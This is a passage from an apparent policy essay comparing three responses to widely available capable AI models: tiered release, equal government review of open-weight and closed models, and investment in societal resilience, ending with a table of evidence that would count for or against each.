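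National borders are a bigger problem for this proposal. MacCarthy's answer is to cooperate with China, which already works with the United States against online child abuse and cyber scams. The US could also require any model sold there to pass its review. MacCarthy argues that the US gives up that leverage by exempting open-weight models.

"Equal" review could mean that a government gives both kinds of model the same tests and the same pass mark, or that it demands more of an open-weight model because nobody can withdraw it later. MacCarthy's argument supports the same tests. The irreversibility that Özcan and colleagues stress is a reason for a stricter pass mark for open-weight models, at least for abilities that could cause mass harm.

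### Preparing society instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect very capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. Its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on where a model came from. A hospital with well-protected computers is safer whether an attacker uses a closed model, a stolen one or a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private server.

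*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as the capacity to adapt and treats it as a complement to limits on models. Toner's examples include helping power and water companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these measures would be useful even without AI, since criminals already attack hospitals and pandemics can start naturally.

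Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves. This supports a good objection, because it applies to defenders too. A hospital can't replace its old systems in six months just because a new model has come out, whereas a small criminal group has no procurement rules to follow. The best reply is that defenders should start before a particular threat appears, which makes forecasts more valuable. But slow institutions are also a reason to want some delay in releases, so resilience doesn't make the other two proposals unnecessary.

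### What would change the argument

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. Policy proposals seldom include predictions that are so easy to check, but some observations would clearly strengthen or weaken the case for each of these three proposals.

| Proposal | Would count for it | Would count against it |
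|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Tests before publication identify the models that attackers later find most useful | Developers outside the scheme publish equally capable models within weeks |
| Equal review | Reviewers find serious faults in open-weight models, and developers fix them before publication | Models that fail remain as widely used as before |
| Investment in resilience | Damage stays level as capable models spread, especially in sectors that invested | Well-funded defenders with early warning still can't fix known weaknesses before a desktop model can exploit them |

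Such evidence will arrive much sooner for hacking than for biological weapons. Cyberattacks happen constantly, and most do limited damage, so defenders can count them and adjust. With biological weapons, the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of disasters so far as proof of safety. Decisions about models that might help with such weapons will have to rest on controlled tests, which are a less certain guide than experience.
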